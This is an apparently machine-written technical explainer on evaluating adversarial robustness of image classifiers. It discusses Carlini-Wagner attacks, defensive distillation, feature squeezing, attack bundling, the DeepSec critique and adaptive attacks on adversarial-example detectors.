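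Papernot's group attacked distilled networks with JSMA-F, the version of JSMA that takes gradients of the probabilities. It considers only pairs of pixels that raise the target class's probability and lower the sum of the other classes' probabilities. If every gradient is zero, no pair qualifies and the attack stops.

JSMA-Z takes gradients of the logits, so the softmax can't affect it. Carlini and Wagner say it fails because it treats all logits as equally important. Suppose changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The change would bring the image closer to the target class, since the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. But JSMA-Z rejects it because the sum of the other logits rises. According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation makes this flaw worse by making the logits T times larger.

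That explanation is incomplete. If distillation only multiplied the logits by 100, JSMA-Z would rank the pixel pairs in the same order and return the same images. The distilled network must also differ in some other way, perhaps in how the logits of the unlikely classes vary from image to image.

In the short paper, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T, taking gradients of the resulting probabilities, and scoring single pixels with a difference instead of scoring pairs with a product. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the target class in 96.4% of cases and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of cases and changed 45 pixels. These results rule out the near-total protection that the original JSMA results had suggested, but they don't show that distillation made the network weaker, because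 Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for the distilled network.

### The unexplained FGSM result

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner first attribute FGSM's failure against defensive distillation to vanishing gradients. But they add that distillation still works against FGSM after they divide the logits by the temperature T, the step that makes L-BFGS succeed, and that they can't explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's note for this result, although the note doesn't mention dividing the logits.

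Later experiments partly explain why FGSM failed. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained a network to distinguish two MNIST digits and distilled it at T = 30. Untargeted FGSM and BIM failed against it, but their targeted versions succeeded, even though with two classes both versions push the input toward the same wrong label.

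The difference comes from the arithmetic of cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the label, written as a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for the other. If the network is certain of the first class, the two versions compute:

- untargeted, using the true class: (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)
- targeted, using the other class: (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1)

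Untargeted FGSM fails only because of rounding. With exact arithmetic, the gradient would be tiny, but FGSM would still change every pixel by the same amount because it uses only the gradient's signs. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported that distilled networks were about as vulnerable to targeted FGSM as other networks.

L-BFGS is also a targeted attack, so by this arithmetic it should also have had a usable gradient. However, the gradient is lost if the program rounds the target's probability to 0 before taking the logarithm, rather than calculating the loss directly from the logits. Carlini and Wagner's account of L-BFGS fits a program that rounds first.

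Katzir and Elovici also claim that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks in general, but their evidence doesn't support this. Distillation blocks untargeted attacks that use the saturated softmax. Untargeted attacks that use the logits, or no gradients at all, avoid the problem.

None of this explains why FGSM would still fail after dividing the logits by T. In the two-class case it should succeed, because the division restores the lost signs and untargeted FGSM then makes the same changes as targeted FGSM. Rescaling the logits has also worked against another defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, describes a CIFAR-10 network on which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. PGD, a form of BIM with a random starting point, was ineffective until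 the logits were divided by a constant.

The difference may be because PGD took 100 steps in that test, while FGSM takes only one. The gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the effect of a single step of 0.3, and dividing the logits doesn't help with that. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on the original networks.

### Why a loss on logits still works

The CW penalty f depends only on the logit margin. Until the target's logit is the largest, f rises by 1 for each unit added to the leading logit and falls by 1 for each unit added to the target's. These slopes are the same whether the logits are 5 and 0 or 500 and 0. Computing f involves no exponentials, so no probability can round to zero.

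Inflated logits do call for a much smaller trade-off constant c, but the attack's usual search for c takes care of that.

The AutoAttack paper notes that the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, that the loss ignores some of the logits, which may weaken an attack.

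### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100, the setting Papernot's group had found hardest to attack. They report that all the previous attacks failed and that their own three succeeded on every image. The table compares the mean distances with those for the undefended networks:

| Undefended → distilled | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
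|---|---|---|---|
| CW L0, MNIST (pixels) | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| CW L0, CIFAR-10 (pixels) | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| CW L2, MNIST | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| CW L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| CW L∞, MNIST | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| CW L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The entry of 0.002 is almost certainly wrong. It would mean that distillation cut the L∞ distance to the easiest CIFAR-10 targets to less than a quarter of its previous value, while every other distance in the table rose. It is also only half a brightness level, and after rounding to whole levels, any changed image has an L∞ distance of at least one level, or 0.0039. The average could be 0.002 only if about half the images needed no change because the network already misclassified them, but a network with about 80%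 accuracy misclassifies only about a fifth. The correct figure may be 0.02, printed with an extra zero. On the undefended network, the distance to the easiest target was 71% of the average distance, and the same ratio here would give about 0.016.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value", with CW L0 and CW L2 performing slightly worse than on undistilled networks and CW L∞ about the same. This is a fair description of the MNIST results, where the average distances rose by 12% to 25%. It is less accurate for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance rose by 82%, the average L∞ distance rose by 77%, and the L2 distance to the easiest target more than doubled.

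The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the network, so the CIFAR-10 increase could mean that CW L2 searches less well on a distilled network. Results from an independent attack suggest that at least part of the increase is real. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the network returns. It starts from a random image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge ran it on networks trained and distilled with Carlini and Wagner's code. With distillation, the median squared distance rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 millionths on CIFAR-10. In ordinary L2 distance, the increase is 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10.

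Distillation probably made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to fool, at least in this one training run, but the practical gain was small. An L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than three brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.5 levels without distillation, and both changes are practically invisible.

The gain was also far smaller than expected. Using JSMA, Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation forced an attacker to change about nine times as many input values on MNIST and six to seven times as many on CIFAR-10. With CW L0 and the easiest target, the number of changed pixels rose by only 18% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10.

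### Varying the temperature

The original evidence for the defence included a clear trend with temperature. These are Papernot and colleagues' success rates for JSMA:

| Temperature T | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% | 82.23% | 24.67% | 6.78% | 1.34% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.78% | 87.67% | 67% | 47.56% | 18.23% | 5.11% |

A rounding problem would also produce a steady trend like this, even if the temperature did not cause the robustness, because the logits grow in proportion to T. If an MNIST image's top two logits differ by 10 at T = 1, they differ by about 50 at T = 5 and 100 at T = 10, which is past the point where the smaller probabilities round to zero. Each increase in T pushes more images past that point.

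Carlini and Wagner trained new MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 to separate the two explanations. JSMA's success rate again fell rapidly as the temperature rose. The mean distance found by CW L2 with random targets had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, this distance should have risen.

Since distance doesn't depend on T, the high temperature is unlikely to have caused the increase from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. Soft labels or ordinary variation between training runs are more plausible causes. Carlini and Wagner don't report varying T on CIFAR-10, where the increase was larger, so the temperature may have had some effect there.

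### Testing with images from another network

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. Their test uses this in three steps:

1. Run CW L2 on an undefended network with a high confidence parameter κ, so that the target's logit must lead by a wide margin.
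2. Give the resulting images to the defended network.
3. Count how many it misclassifies.

With κ = 0, the attack stops just beyond the first network's class boundary. A second network's boundary is in a slightly different place, so that network still classifies many of these images correctly. A higher κ moves the image further into the target class, which makes it more likely to cross both boundaries.

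As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's boundaries may be slightly further from the images, or less similar to those of the first network. Its inflated logits can't explain the difference, because κ is measured on the undefended network.

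The test needs only the defended network's labels, so it still works if the gradients are zero or don't exist. If gradient-based attacks on the defended network find nothing, but adversarial images made on another network fool it, adversarial examples exist and the direct attacks are missing them. This is the sign of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attacks need without removing the adversarial examples. Distillation showed this sign in other studies too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker can evade distillation by training a substitute network and attacking that instead.

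A failed transfer proves much less than a successful one, since the two networks may make different mistakes. Carlini and Wagner argue that a robust defence must stop transfer, because otherwise an attacker could always work on an easier network, but stopping transfer isn't enough to make a defence robust. The transfer test is also a poor measure of distance, because a higher κ usually requires a larger change, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how large the changes were at κ = 40. The Boundary Attack measures distance without gradients, but it has to run the classifier far more often. On one ImageNet network it did so about 1.2 million times per image, while CW L2 needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward ones.

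In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), two of the defence's inventors, acknowledge that both transferred images and optimisation attacks can evade the original method, and say that the optimisation attacks succeed because of gradient masking. They propose a variant that keeps T at 1 throughout and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. In a preliminary test on MNIST, transferred images fooled the variant about as often as direct attacks did, which suggests that it doesn't mask gradients in the same way. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work could still evade it when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

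## Why the attacks are run together with FGSM and BIM

FGSM and BIM are still worth running alongside the Carlini-Wagner attacks, despite the distillation results. BIM is nearly as good as CW L∞ on undefended networks and takes much less computation. Some defences also stop the Carlini-Wagner attacks but fail to stop most FGSM images.

### CW L∞ against FGSM and BIM

Carlini and Wagner compared the three L∞ attacks on undefended networks. For FGSM and BIM, they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target class. The table gives the mean L∞ distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets:

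| | FGSM | BIM | CW L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 0.22 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.13 (100%) |
| MNIST, random target | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| MNIST, hardest target | none (0%) | 0.26 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
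| ImageNet, easiest target | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| ImageNet, random target | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| ImageNet, hardest target | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

FGSM reached a random target on only about half the CIFAR-10 images, even though it could use any ε. It computes a single direction, and ε only sets how far to move along it. If that line never enters the target class's region, no ε will work. BIM can change direction at every step, which is why it almost never failed. FGSM's average distances leave out the images it failed on, which were presumably the harder ones. Even so, its average distance for random targets on CIFAR-10 is more than twice that of CW L∞.

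The gap between BIM and CW L∞ is much smaller. With random targets, CW L∞'s distance was 7% lower on CIFAR-10, 16% lower on MNIST and 40% lower on ImageNet. With the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, BIM's distance was lower, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. The difference is only about a third of a brightness level, but it contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. This may be because CW L∞ lowers its limit τ by 10% at a time and stops after the first failure, which can leave τ slightly above the smallest limit that would have worked.

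Later in the paper, Carlini and Wagner describe their L∞ attack more modestly, as comparable in quality to prior work but with a higher success rate. Its success rate was higher than BIM's only on ImageNet, by one or two percentage points.

Carlini and Wagner estimate that CW L∞ is about ten times slower than BIM. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini co-wrote, recommends starting with CW L2 for L2, but with PGD, the form of BIM with a random starting point, for L∞.

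### A defence that catches the stronger attacks

Xu and colleagues ran all these attacks to test their own defence, feature squeezing. People can recognise a picture with fewer colours and less fine detail, so a classifier should usually manage too. The defence runs the classifier on the image as received and on simplified copies of it. If the predictions differ too much, it rejects the image as adversarial.

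The CIFAR-10 version makes three copies of the image. One has 32 levels per colour instead of 256, and another goes through a 2×2 median filter. The third goes through a filter that replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches nearby.

Reducing the number of levels removes small changes by rounding. To get 16 levels, the filter multiplies each value by 15, rounds it to a whole number and divides by 15. A pixel at 0.40 becomes 6 and then 0.40 again. If an attack has raised it to 0.42, it becomes 6.3, which also rounds to 6, so the change disappears. If the attack has raised it to 0.45, it becomes 6.75, which rounds to 7, and the pixel ends up at about 0.47, so the change grows from 0.05 to about 0.07.

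The defence compares the predictions for an image and a filtered copy by adding up the absolute differences between their class probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2. Suppose there are three classes and an adversarial image gets probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. If the filtered copy gets 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the score is 0.88 + 0.89 + 0.01 = 1.78. If the filter has little effect and the copy gets 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02, the score is 0.18. The defence uses the highest score among the copies, because different filters undo different attacks.

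Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that the defence would reject no more than 5% of them. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, and the defence rejected 4.9% of the ordinary images in a separate test set. The next table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the defence rejected. Where there are two figures, they are for the next-class and least-likely targets.

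| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77% | 79% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 84%, 89% | out of memory |
| CW L∞ | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| CW L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91%, 100% |
| CW L0 | 91%, 94% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the defence caught nearly all the Carlini-Wagner images and missed most of the FGSM ones. Each detection rate is based on only about 50 images, so the true rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 could be from 12% to 34%, but the gap between FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

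An attacker needs an image that fools the classifier and gets past the detector. FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85% of images, and the detector missed 79% of those, so about 67% of its attempts succeeded. The same calculation gives about 41% for BIM, 2% for CW L∞ with a next-class target and zero for CW L2. An evaluation using only the Carlini-Wagner attacks would have made the defence look almost perfect.

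The order is different on MNIST, where the defence caught every FGSM image and CW L0 was the hardest attack to detect. An evaluator couldn't have predicted which attack would evade detection without trying several.

### Why FGSM images are harder to catch

A minimum-norm attack makes only enough change to succeed, so a filter that removes even a little of it can restore the correct label. In an earlier note on the same defence, Xu and colleagues say that changing the input as little as possible helps make these attacks effective but also makes squeezing work so well against them. FGSM makes a cruder and larger change. Its CIFAR-10 images had an average L2 distance of 0.86, almost twice the 0.45 of CW L∞, so more of the change was likely to survive filtering.

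Kurakin and colleagues had found something similar by printing adversarial images and photographing them with a phone. With ε at 16 brightness levels, this process restored the correct label on 12.5% of the FGSM images, 40.4% of the BIM images, and 72.2% of the images made by BIM when it targeted the least likely class. The attacks had the same L∞ limit, but the iterative ones relied on finer patterns that printing and photography disturbed more easily. In separate tests with blur, noise and JPEG compression, FGSM images were again the most likely to stay misclassified.

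The size of the change doesn't explain the BIM results, though. On CIFAR-10, BIM's images were closer to the originals than CW L∞'s were, with an average L∞ distance of 0.008 compared with 0.012 and an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.45. The detector still missed 45% of the BIM images and almost none of the CW L∞ ones. Xu and colleagues only "suspect" that larger changes make FGSM and BIM harder to detect, and leave the question to future research.

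Xu's group had tuned the CW attacks in this test to produce confident mistakes rather than marginal ones. High confidence may not help an image survive filtering. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only BIM images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, photographing them restored the correct label for 60%, compared with 40.4% for randomly chosen images. They suggest that BIM reaches high confidence by fitting its changes closely to the exact pixel values, which makes those changes fragile.

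The choice of target may also explain BIM's advantage. BIM was untargeted, so its images could end up in an easily reached class, and Wei and colleagues found that filtering works less well against such attacks. But in the earlier note, Xu and colleagues found a negligible difference between targeted and untargeted versions of all three Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. After median filtering, the network's accuracy was 67% on the targeted CW L2 images and 68% on the untargeted ones, and the L0 and L∞ figures were equally close. The reason for BIM's advantage is still unclear.

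The detection rates also depend heavily on the attack settings. When Sharma and Chen (2018) raised the confidence parameter κ from 10 to 50 in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, the success rate of CW L2 with next-class targets against the CIFAR-10 detector rose from 0% to 98%.

### Each norm tests something different

The individual filters show why an evaluation needs more than one distance measure. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the network recovered the correct label when it saw only the filtered image. These are the MNIST results for next-class targets:

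| | CW L∞ | CW L2 | CW L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy with one-bit filter | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Accuracy with 2×2 median filter | 70% | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy with 3×3 median filter | 43% | 51% | 67% |
| Average largest change to a pixel | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The one-bit filter turns every pixel black or white, with a cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. If CW L∞ raises a black pixel to 0.25, the filter makes it black again, so only the few grey pixels near the edges of the digit can cross the cut-off. CW L2 changes some pixels more, and a few of these cross it. CW L0 turns black pixels almost fully white, and the filter leaves them white.

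The 3×3 median filter did best against CW L0, whose changed pixels are often isolated. It did worst against CW L∞, which changes about half the pixels in the image, so a changed pixel's neighbours have often changed too.

The one-bit filter would have looked like a perfect defence if tested only with CW L∞, and useless if tested only with CW L0.

### Does stopping CW L2 stop the others?

These results seem to contradict Carlini and Wagner's claim that "a defense that prevents our L2 attack will prevent our other attacks". With the one-bit filter, the network classified 83% of the CW L2 images correctly and none of the CW L0 images. Carlini and Wagner make the claim in their conclusion, without proof or a test, as their reason for advising defenders to concentrate on L2.

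However, Xu's group made those images by attacking the network without the filter. The 83% is therefore the share of these particular images that the filter repaired, and an attacker who knew about the filter would have made different ones.

The CW L0 results give an estimate of how far away those other images are. CW L0 changed 37 pixels per image on average, and the network misclassified every image even after filtering. The filter's output depends only on which side of 0.5 each pixel is on, so an attacker could get the same filtered image by moving each of those pixels just past 0.5. That takes a change of at most about 0.5 per pixel, so the average L2 distance would be at most about 0.5 × √37, or 3.0.

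The images CW L2 produced for the unfiltered network had an average L2 distance of 2.9. The filtered network therefore has adversarial examples at almost the same distance, and CW L2 missed them because it was attacking the unfiltered network. CW L2's distances would have been smaller with κ set to 0, so the filter may still have added some L2 robustness. But the one-bit filter does little to stop an L2 attacker, so it isn't a counterexample to Carlini and Wagner's claim.

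Part of the claim follows from arithmetic. Suppose an image has n pixel values and no adversarial example within an L2 distance of r. Any change that fools the network must then satisfy two conditions:

- L∞ distance > r/√n, because n changes of size s have an L2 distance of at most s√n
- number of changed values > r², because no single value can change by more than 1

These guarantees are weak in practice. If r is 1.76 on MNIST, the average distance for CW L2 with random targets, the L∞ distance must exceed 1.76/28 = 0.063 and the attacker must change at least four pixels. Carlini and Wagner found averages of 0.16 and 16 pixels. On ImageNet, with 268,203 values and an r of 0.96, the guaranteed L∞ distance is only 0.0019, or half a brightness level. A defence could double the L2 distance on ImageNet and still guarantee no more than one brightness level of L∞ robustness.

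L2 is still a sensible choice for someone who can test only one norm, because a result under L∞ implies even less about the other norms. If no adversarial example exists within an L∞ distance of 0.13, it follows only that any adversarial example must be more than 0.13 away in L2. But a defender who claims robustness under L∞ or L0 needs to test under that norm.

### What each attack contributes

FGSM is a quick check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against using it alone, because it was never meant to be a strong attack and many weak defences stop it almost completely. For example, a simple form of adversarial training can distort the gradient near each image so that it no longer points in a useful direction. FGSM's success is still informative, and BIM should do better than FGSM at the same ε. If BIM does worse, the evaluator has probably set it up wrongly or the defence is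 interfering with the gradients.

BIM keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit, ε, so it suits a defence that claims to work up to a particular ε, and robust accuracy is easy to compare with other results at the same ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also uses fixed-limit attacks to measure distances, by running a binary search for the smallest ε that works on each image. Finding the right limit among 32 brightness levels takes five runs. Xu's group measured 0.2 seconds per BIM run on CIFAR-10, so five runs would take about a second per image, compared with 225 seconds for CW L∞. A thorough BIM run would need more steps than theirs, but it would probably still be faster.

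CW L2 looks for the smallest change under the L2 norm, which FGSM and BIM weren't designed for. It is also unaffected by a saturated softmax, so it is useful alongside BIM, which can fail in that case. The 2019 guidelines recommend combining BIM or PGD with a different kind of attack, because the two are nearly the same and running both adds little.

Running several attacks on the same images also helps evaluators find errors in an attack that they would miss if they ran it alone. If BIM fools the network at ε = 0.03 but CW L∞ returns a distance of 0.05 for the same image and target, the CW search has stopped too early.

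### Taking the worst case for each image

Once several attacks have run, the evaluator has to combine their results. Suppose FGSM, BIM and CW L∞ attack five images, and a success counts only if the L∞ distance is at most 0.03:

| Image | FGSM | BIM | CW L∞ | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 2 | correct | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 3 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
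| 4 | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Averaging the three attacks gives a robust accuracy of 53%, and using the best single attack gives 40%. But an attacker who can run all three would use BIM on image 3 and CW L∞ on image 4, leaving only one image in five correctly classified. The right figure is 20%. As a formula, it is

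robust accuracy = meanₓ minₐ f(a(x))

where f(a(x)) is 1 if the network still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum comes before the mean. For minimum-norm attacks, the equivalent is to keep the smallest distance that any attack found for each image.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls running attacks together "attack bundling" and shows how misleading the best single attack can be. If each of 100 attacks fools the network on only one of 100 images, and on a different image for each attack, then every attack has a success rate of 1%. The network therefore appears 99% robust when judged by the best single attack, even though an attacker can fool it on every image.

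Real attacks overlap much more than this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. In an MNIST test by Goodfellow, adding a less computationally demanding attack and random noise to a strong version of PGD made it only slightly stronger. The combined figure is still the better one to report, because it requires no further attack runs.

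Bundling assumes that an attacker can try several attacks on an image before choosing one. This is easy with a private copy of the network. It is harder if the attacker can only reach the network through an online service that blocks suspicious users, or if the defence's answers vary randomly, so that an image that worked once might fail the next time.

Averaging can also make a defence look better when strong attacks are added. Xu and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 84.5% for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, pooled across eleven attacks. Six of these are Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the detector caught almost every time. The detection rates for the other five average only 65%. A worst-case measure avoids this problem because adding an attack can never raise the result.

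### The DeepSec critique

The best-known dispute over averaging concerns DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences that includes 16 attacks and 13 defences. Xiang Ling and colleagues described the platform and drew general conclusions from its results in *DEEPSEC: A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019). In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), Carlini argued that most of those results were invalid.

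One of his objections is that DeepSec ranks defences by their average accuracy across attacks. On CIFAR-10, this put NAT, an early form of adversarial training, first, although stronger attacks had already shown that it was less robust than adversarial training with PGD under every distance measure. Averaging may not be the only cause of the error, because DeepSec also trained its PGD version incorrectly, using a network that was too small and 20 passes through the data instead of 83.

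The average also mixed attacks with different norms. As Carlini explains, a score of 60% means that an attacker who picks a norm at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%), and then a random attack for that norm, would fail 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way, and the norm percentages only reflect how many attacks of each kind DeepSec happened to include. Many of the defences were also claimed to be robust under only one norm, so it was unfair to test them under the others without saying so.

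Some of DeepSec's attacks were much weaker than they should have been. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, DeepSec's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same network. DeepSec reported success rates of 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD, although earlier work had reported 100%. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences between attacks in DeepSec's tables could be due to chance.

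Another comparison made a one-step attack look stronger than its iterative version. DeepSec reported that FGSM aimed at the least-likely class had a 39% success rate against a network defended with PGD adversarial training, while the iterative attack with the same target had a 16.3% success rate. But DeepSec tested each attack only on images that already fooled an undefended network, which left 134 images for the one-step attack and 1,000 for the iterative attack. The one-step attack therefore fooled the defended network on about 52 images and the iterative attack on 163.

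This selection was possible because DeepSec made all its adversarial images on an undefended network and then tested each defended network on them. Carlini argues that such a test measures only whether images transfer between networks, although DeepSec presented it as a white-box evaluation. Taking the worst case for each image can't fix this, because none of the attacks had access to the defence. The same limitation applies to the feature-squeezing results for all eleven attacks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker didn't know about the filters.

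## What surviving a Carlini-Wagner attack does not show

DeepSec and Xu's group both tested defences on images made to fool an undefended network. This is the easiest way to use a Carlini-Wagner attack because the code needs no changes, but attacking the whole defended system can give the opposite result.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a defence that blurs each image by replacing every pixel with the average of a 3×3 block. When they made CW L2 images on the ordinary network and then blurred them, 80% no longer fooled the classifier. They then treated the blur as an extra first layer and ran CW L2 on the combined network. The adversarial images were on average no farther from the originals than without the blur, so the first result did not show that the defence made the classifier harder to fool with small changes.

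### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

The blur was one of ten methods for detecting adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner tested, taken from seven papers. They considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks the undefended network.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector, including its weights.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy and attack that.

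They used CW L2 throughout, with a new objective where the defence called for one.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported even against the zero-knowledge attacker, partly because the original tests had used weaker attacks. One detector, which reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images but only 81% of CW L2 images, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train, so a better-trained copy might have scored higher. They had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because no code was available.

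A detector by Grosse and colleagues did very well in the zero-knowledge test. To build it, the defender trains a network, makes an adversarial example from every training image, and then trains a second network with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, the second network put 98.5% of the standard CW L2 images in the extra class and correctly labeled about half of the rest, so the attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of the images.

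Carlini and Wagner then ran CW L2 directly on the second network. It succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distance of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. The detector had learned to recognise the images that CW L2 makes for one particular network, but there were many other adversarial images nearby.

The limited-knowledge attack also worked. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, attacked one network and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. Without the detector, the same procedure succeeded as often at a mean distance of 5.1. Keeping the weights secret therefore more than doubled the change an attacker needed, but the detector increased it by only 4%.

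### Writing the defence into the objective

Grosse's detector is easy to attack because its "adversarial" label is just an extra class in the classifier. The CW penalty compares the target class's logit with the highest of all the others, including the "adversarial" logit, so pushing the penalty to zero both makes the target class win and avoids detection.

Other detectors are separate networks that output a score D, which is positive when an image looks adversarial. For these, Carlini and Wagner built a combined classifier with one additional logit:

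logit for "adversarial" = (D + 1) × highest ordinary logit

Suppose an attack has raised the target's logit to 8, the next class is at 6, and the detector's score is 0.5. The additional logit is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so the logit margin is 12 − 8 = 4. The image already fools the classifier, but the attack has to continue because the margin is positive. If the attack lowers the detector's score to −0.5, the additional logit falls to 4, the margin becomes 6 − 8 = −2, and the image fools both the classifier and the detector. The formula assumes that the highest ordinary logit is positive. The rest of CW L2 stays the same.

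Another way is to add a second penalty to the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · (f(x + δ) + g(x + δ))

Here g is positive when the defence would reject the image and zero when it would accept it. Carlini and Wagner used this form against a detector that uses the network's last hidden layer to measure how closely an image resembles the training images of its assigned class. They first ran ordinary CW L2, then optimised the new objective starting from its result.

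Choosing g badly can make a weak defence look strong. One detector runs the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first turned this variation into an additional logit, as above, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. The variation depends on probabilities rather than logits, so no value of c worked well, as with the probability-based penalties in the original paper.

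Their second attempt left out the detector's formula. They fixed several random patterns of switched-off neurons and added up the usual CW penalty for each, so that the network had to predict the target class under all of them. When it does, the predictions agree and the detector has no disagreement to detect. This version succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

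| Defence | Standard CW L2 images caught | Mean L2 distance when attacked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.26, up from 2.05 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | 98% | 2.31, up from 2.05 |
| Detector on inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Random neurons switched off, MNIST | 75% | 3.68, up from 2.05 |
| Random neurons switched off, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1.1, about five times as far |
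| 3×3 blur, MNIST | 80% (corrected) | no increase |

The first column does not reliably predict the second. The detector with the extra class caught the most standard images but added only 10% to the distance. On MNIST, switching off random neurons caught fewer images but added 80% to the distance. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, although the adversarial examples that fooled it on CIFAR-10 were still imperceptible.

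### Two later attacks on feature squeezing

Feature squeezing detected every image made with the CW L2 attack in Xu's CIFAR-10 test. Two groups later evaded it, one by adapting the attack and the other by changing only its settings.

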